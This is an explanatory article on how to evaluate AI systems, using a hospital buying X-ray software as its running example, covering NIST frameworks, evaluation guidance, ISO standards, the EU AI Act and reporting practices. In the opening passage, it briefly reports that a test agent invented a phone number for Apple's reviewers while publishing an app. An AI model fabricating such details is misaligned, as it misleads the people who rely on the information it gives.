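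In their first test, the researchers asked an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 to create a simple breathing-exercise app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent wrote and submitted the app in 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The agent needed one avoidable intervention, because it couldn't find login details that the researchers had already given it. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The whole test cost about $1,000, of which about $25 went on developing and submitting the app and most of the rest on checking whether Apple had replied.

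A coding benchmark would have missed the invented phone number, because its tasks wouldn't have required one. Benchmarks can also make an agent look less capable than it is, for example if a website blocks it with a puzzle meant to keep out bots. In an open-world evaluation, a person can solve the puzzle and let the agent continue, which helps show what agents can do under favourable conditions. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their result a month before publishing it, so that the company could prepare for many automated submissions.

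An evaluation with one run can't show how often an agent succeeds. An agent that can publish an app only 5% of the time could still pass. Other researchers can't repeat the test exactly, because websites and reviewers change. Human help also makes it harder to say how much the agent did by itself. Kapoor and colleagues therefore advise against using such tests to compare the accuracy of different agents.

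The hospital could use the same method for the agent that books follow-up scans. It could let the agent arrange care for one patient who needs three departments and an interpreter, with a staff member approving every step. That could uncover problems that 1,000 simple test bookings would miss, but the hospital would still need the simple bookings to estimate how often the agent fails.

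## What risk frameworks and standards ask for

If the hospital buys the product, its board, its insurer and perhaps a regulator will want to know how the hospital made the decision. Several frameworks and standards list what a hospital should measure and record, but most let the hospital decide how good the results have to be.

### NIST's four functions

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for voluntary use. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions:

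- GOVERN: assign responsibilities, find out which laws apply and decide how much risk to accept.
- MAP: describe the system's purpose, users and setting, and the harm it could do.
- MEASURE: test the system and track its risks.
- MANAGE: decide whether to go ahead, reduce the risks and respond when something goes wrong.

Under MAP, the hospital records that a missed pneumonia leaves a patient untreated overnight. Under MEASURE, it counts the misses, and under MANAGE, it switches the product off after a bad month. GOVERN applies across the other three and includes deciding who has the authority to switch the product off. Organisations can choose the parts that suit them, as NIST does not intend the list as a checklist.

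MEASURE has four parts. An organisation chooses its methods and metrics, starting with the most significant risks, and documents any risk that it can't or won't measure. It evaluates the system for the characteristics of trustworthy AI. It tracks risks over time, including those that nobody can yet measure well. Finally, it checks whether its measurements work, using field data and the views of experts and users.

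The last part is easy to skip. If the morning readings reveal far more missed pneumonias than the hospital expected from the test, it should stop relying on the test's figure, whether the test was unrepresentative or something has changed since.

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) lists seven reasons why AI risks are hard to measure:

- A supplier and a buyer may use different metrics, and the supplier may not disclose its own.
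- New risks emerge after the first assessment.
- Experts don't agree on robust ways to measure risk and trustworthiness, and people can oversimplify or game the metrics they have.
- A risk may look different early and late in a system's life.
- Results from a laboratory may differ from those in real use.
- Opaque systems are harder to assess.
- A system that assists or replaces people needs a human baseline, which is hard to produce systematically because AI systems do different tasks from people and do them differently.

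The hospital can get a baseline for reading films by having radiologists read the same films. It would struggle to get one for a product that also re-sorts the whole waiting list after every new X-ray, because no one on staff does that. NIST points out that being unable to measure a risk doesn't make the risk high or low. The hospital should record a risk it can't measure as unknown instead of leaving it out.

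NIST says on the web page for its *AI Risk Management Framework* that it is revising the 2023 version. It had not released a new version by early December 2026, so the original is still the one to use. NIST has supplemented it with a profile for generative AI, published in July 2024, and an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. NIST's website now lists the framework, under its old name, on the *Super intelligence* page.

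### The hospital's evidence under MEASURE

The table below matches some of the hospital's evidence to the numbered parts of MEASURE.

| Part of MEASURE | The hospital's evidence | What the hospital must decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1: Start with the most significant risks and document what goes unmeasured | A count of missed pneumonias, and a note that the test ignores infections with no visible signs | How much may go unmeasured |
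| 1.3: Involve independent assessors or experts who didn't develop the system | Reference answers from three radiologists with no ties to the supplier | How many assessors it needs |
| 2.3: Test in conditions similar to real use | 96 of 100 pneumonias flagged, with an interval from 90.2% to 98.4% | The lowest acceptable share |
| 2.5: Show that the system is valid and reliable, and document the limits of the results | Repeated readings, and a note that all the films came from one hospital | How often repeated readings must agree |
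| 2.6: Show that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance | The expected number of patients left untreated overnight | The tolerance |
| 2.7: Evaluate security and resilience | Hours that specialists spent attacking the product, and its recovery time | How many hours are enough |
| 2.11: Evaluate fairness and bias | Sensitivity for each group of patients | The largest acceptable gap |
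| 3.1: Track risks over time | Missed pneumonias found in the morning readings | When to switch the product off |
| 4.3: Use field data to identify improvements and declines | A comparison of test results with results on the wards | How large a gap calls for a new test |

NIST's framework doesn't supply the entries in the last column, because it sets no level of *risk tolerance*, meaning how much risk an organisation is ready to bear to reach its goals. The hospital chose the 95% requirement for flagged pneumonias itself. Another hospital could require 85%, follow MEASURE just as faithfully, and approve a product that this hospital would reject.

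NIST says that in some cases, such as when severe harm is already happening or the system poses a catastrophic risk, an organisation should stop developing and using the system until someone can manage the risk.

### Newer guidance on running tests

The 2023 framework tells organisations to document their test sets and metrics, but not how to choose prompts or how many times to run each item. NIST has begun to fill this gap for automated benchmarks of language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. It has three stages:

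1. Define the objectives of the evaluation and select benchmarks.
2. Implement and run the evaluation.
3. Analyse and report the results.

The final stage includes sharing details of the evaluation and qualifying claims based on it. Public comments on the draft closed on 31 March, and NIST had not issued a final version by early December. The hospital could apply the draft to the report-writing version of its product and to its booking agent. The version that only flags X-rays isn't a language model, but the three stages would suit it too. NIST covers statistical analysis separately in AI 800-3 and uplift studies in the draft SP 2400-801.

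The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, published its own guidance in July 2026. It builds on the NIST draft but is for outside evaluators who use existing tests. They should take these steps:

1. State the purpose of the evaluation, define the construct and explain why the test measures it.
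2. Survey existing benchmarks, read some of their items, and check their difficulty, size, quality and risk of contamination.
3. Design the protocol and experiment with elicitation.
4. Write the code in separate modules, with a numbered version for every change.
5. Run a small trial before the full test, and keep complete logs.
6. Look for faults throughout, especially by reading the logs of failed or unusual runs.

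The Network recommends a baseline for evaluations meant to compare AI with another way of doing the work. The baseline has to be statistically robust, so one radiologist's score would not be enough. But evaluators will need other sources for practical details, such as whom to recruit and how much time to give them.

The Network advises evaluators to decide deliberately whether to automate grading, because automation can steer them towards measuring whatever a machine can easily score. For example, the hospital might end up counting the findings in each report when it wanted to know whether the report would mislead a doctor. Evaluators who use an AI grader should check it against human judgements on a representative sample, and may want to use several graders or rubrics. They should also consider whether a fixed rule could do the scoring instead.

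The guidance does not cover building new tests, red teaming, most problems specific to agents, assessments that need subject experts, tests of how a model tends to behave, uplift studies or open-world evaluations. It also leaves out how to interpret results, so it can't help the hospital decide what a score justifies.

The Network also does not say which steps an evaluator with little money should take first. The hospital should probably start by checking random samples of its reference answers and of any AI grader's verdicts, because errors in either affect every score that follows.

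### Objections to the NIST draft

Researchers at Princeton University argue that the draft concentrates on what systems can do and neglects how reliably they do it. They want reliability to be a separate evaluation objective because NIST's own framework treats "valid and reliable" as the foundation of trustworthiness. The draft presents the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but the researchers would make repeated runs a basic requirement.

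They also warn that faulty answer keys can distort measures of reliability more than they distort accuracy. If an agent is right and confident but the key is wrong, the agent looks overconfident. When the researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from τ-bench, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

The researchers want NIST to treat the release of full transcripts as a precondition for judging safety. In their τ-bench transcripts, the most common violations were incorrect charges or refunds, which the final accuracy scores did not show. A hospital couldn't publish transcripts that contain patients' details, but it could let an outside reviewer read them under a confidentiality agreement.

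The case for repeated runs is strong, at least for agents, but repetition makes testing more expensive. Running 1,000 test bookings five times means 5,000 bookings, and testing reworded requests or tool failures adds more. A hospital with a small budget could run all 1,000 once, then run a random 200 of them four more times. Those 800 extra runs would still show roughly how consistent the agent is.

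Eighteen civil rights and civil society groups, including the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), made a different objection. Their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) argues that the draft gives too little guidance on testing for discrimination. NFHA had tried out the draft by testing whether language models steered homebuyers towards different areas based on race. It concluded that the most consequential decisions come at the start, when the evaluator chooses what to measure. Even a well-run test would miss the discrimination if it measured the wrong thing.

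The groups want evaluators in high-stakes fields to test for both *disparate treatment* and *disparate impact*. Disparate treatment means a system responds differently to people who differ only in a protected characteristic such as race. The hospital could check its booking agent for this by repeating the same requests with only the patients' names changed. Disparate impact means the same treatment leads to worse results for one group. If the agent confirms every appointment by text message, for example, older patients might miss more scans.

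NFHA also asks for stricter standards in fields such as housing, lending and healthcare, including results for each protected group, documented human oversight and monitoring after release. It wants advice on what to do when a test uncovers harm. In its own housing test, people who checked the raw data found invented facts and faulty prompts that automated scoring had missed.

Some of these requests go beyond what NIST can do in a voluntary document. The groups ask it to "require" monitoring and to make some assessments mandatory, which would take a regulator or a law. Others, such as field testing and human review, fall outside the draft's subject, which is automated benchmarks. NIST plans separate guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. But NIST could easily add discrimination to the list of things evaluators should consider measuring, which would address the groups' central complaint.

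### Guidance, certificates and law

NIST, ISO and the EU AI Act differ in who checks a supplier's claim that its product "follows" them, so the three claims are not equivalent.

| Document | Status | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework, NIST AI 800-2, Network guidance | Voluntary guidance | Nobody, unless a contract or another rule requires it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary standard with certification | An outside certification body |
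| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary code that helps a company show it meets its legal duties | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | Law | Regulators, and for some products an outside assessor before sale |

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, responsibilities and procedures that an organisation uses to control its AI. Certification applies to the organisation, so a certified supplier could still sell a product that misses 30 of every 100 pneumonia cases. A hospital buying it would also need test results.

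Other ISO/IEC documents deal more directly with measurement. ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) covers ways to assess classification performance, as the hospital does when it sorts the product's answers into hits, misses and false alarms. ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) defines a quality model for AI systems, including robustness, transparency and how far users can control the system. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 (2020) gives guidance on testing software that contains AI, and ISO and IEC have since started a series on AI testing, numbered 42119. These documents can help the hospital and the supplier agree on what "recall" and "robustness" mean, but they don't set a limit on how many pneumonias a product may miss.

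#### The European rules

As passed in 2024, the EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale, as X-ray software normally does. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Suppliers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, and protect the system against threats such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause errors. The article sets no minimum accuracy, but a hospital could compare the supplier's stated figure with its own results.

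The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and in August 2027 for those in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A hospital in the EU should confirm which date applies to its product before relying on Article 15.

The Commission made its proposal partly because the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had not finished the supporting European standards, which were due in 2025. Once the EU lists such a standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the matching part of the law. Where no listed standard exists, a supplier has to make its own case that its system's accuracy is "appropriate".

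The Code of Practice is for developers of general-purpose models, and its safety chapter is for developers of the most capable ones. The Code would not cover the X-ray product, though it could cover a language model inside the report-writing version. According to the Network, the chapter's Appendix 3 requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. *Internal validity* means the result comes from the model and not from a fault in the test, such as a leaked answer. *Reproducibility* means another team could get the same result by following the same method.

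These requirements can conflict. A fixed set of questions is easy to reproduce but may be a poor guide to performance in real use. Testing a system on a busy hospital ward is realistic, but nobody can repeat the trial exactly. A developer that has to demonstrate all three will usually need more than one kind of test.

### Fixed thresholds or local judgement?

Without a fixed threshold, a hospital could look at the product's results and then choose a tolerance that the product meets. A hospital with long waiting times might be especially tempted to do this. The Princeton researchers point to aviation, where aircraft systems must meet reliability targets before they enter service, and the targets depend on how serious a failure would be. They want reliability thresholds to inform decisions about AI in a similar way.

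The same score can have different consequences in different places. If a product finds 95% of pneumonias and a hospital's radiologist reads the unflagged films the next morning, about one pneumonia patient in 20 waits overnight. In a hospital where nobody reads the unflagged films, those patients may go home untreated. A national minimum of 95% could be stricter than necessary for the first hospital and far too lenient for the second.

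A threshold is also easy to meet if the supplier chooses the test. The product would score higher on a set of films with few faint pneumonias than it would on the wards. It could also pass by chance. A product that finds 92% of pneumonias on average has about an 18% chance of finding at least 95 in a sample of 100. If the supplier tested it on ten separate samples, it would have an 86% chance of passing at least once, and the supplier could advertise that result.

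NIST is therefore right not to set a single threshold in a framework that covers X-rays, chatbots and loan applications. A medical regulator or a college of radiologists is better placed to set one for a single use of the product. It would have to specify how many X-rays to test on and how to choose them, and require the whole confidence interval to lie above the threshold.

A general framework could include other rules that depend much less on context. For example, it could require evaluators to write down their threshold before the test, report the margin of error and disclose every test they ran. The last requirement would expose the supplier that tried ten samples.

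### What a report has to disclose

A reader can't judge a result without knowing how the evaluator got it. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) say the problem is that leaderboards, company blogs and research papers report results differently. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, extracted 730 recommendations, and used them to build a reporting framework. It covers test design, preparation, the run itself, later access and maintenance, and publication.

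An Evaluation Card gathers what is publicly known about a result and answers four questions:

| Question | What the hospital's report would need |
|---|---|
| Could someone else run the test again? | The product's version and cut-off, and the settings of any language model |
| Does the reader know enough to interpret the score? | The definition of pneumonia, the source of the reference answers, the intended use and the known limits |
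| Who reported it? | Whether the supplier, the hospital or an outsider ran the test |
| Is it comparable with other results? | Any differences in films, settings or scoring |

The cards also record exactly what a score refers to. For example, the testing company Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5 had 99.4% accuracy on the advanced questions in MATH-500, but someone might cite that figure as its score on MATH. Similarly, a supplier's "96% on chest X-rays" might cover only films taken with the patient standing.

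Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the maximum length of an answer. For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported on, the developers' records included none of these basic settings, while the outsiders' included 16.6% on average.

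Independent checks were rare. For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported results. Reuel and colleagues also looked at 181 groups of results in which several organisations had used the same metric. In 51.9% of these groups, the results differed by more than their 5% threshold. That threshold doesn't allow for chance, so some of these differences may mean little, especially on small benchmarks.

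The benchmarks appeared to be documented even less completely. The median benchmark had information for 3 of the 28 desired fields (10.7%). But Reuel and colleagues had matching descriptive records for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median falls among those without one. Some of the missing information is probably in the original papers, from which their software didn't collect it, so the figure is better evidence that the information is scattered than that nobody wrote it down.

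The cards show what is missing but include no grades or pass marks. This makes them easier to adopt, since a developer can fill in part of a card and still produce something useful. It also means a developer can leave out an awkward detail, and the only consequence is that readers will see the gap.

An outside auditor could ask for details that a company would prefer to leave out, but the public may still not learn much. CBS News reported in September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that the White House had finalised a voluntary framework in August for testing the most advanced models but had not released it. If a company passes a test under unpublished rules, outsiders can't tell how demanding the test was. An audit report should therefore name the models and versions the auditor examined, the rules it applied, the access it had and the questions it could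 not answer. It should also state who paid for the audit and whether the company could remove findings before publication.
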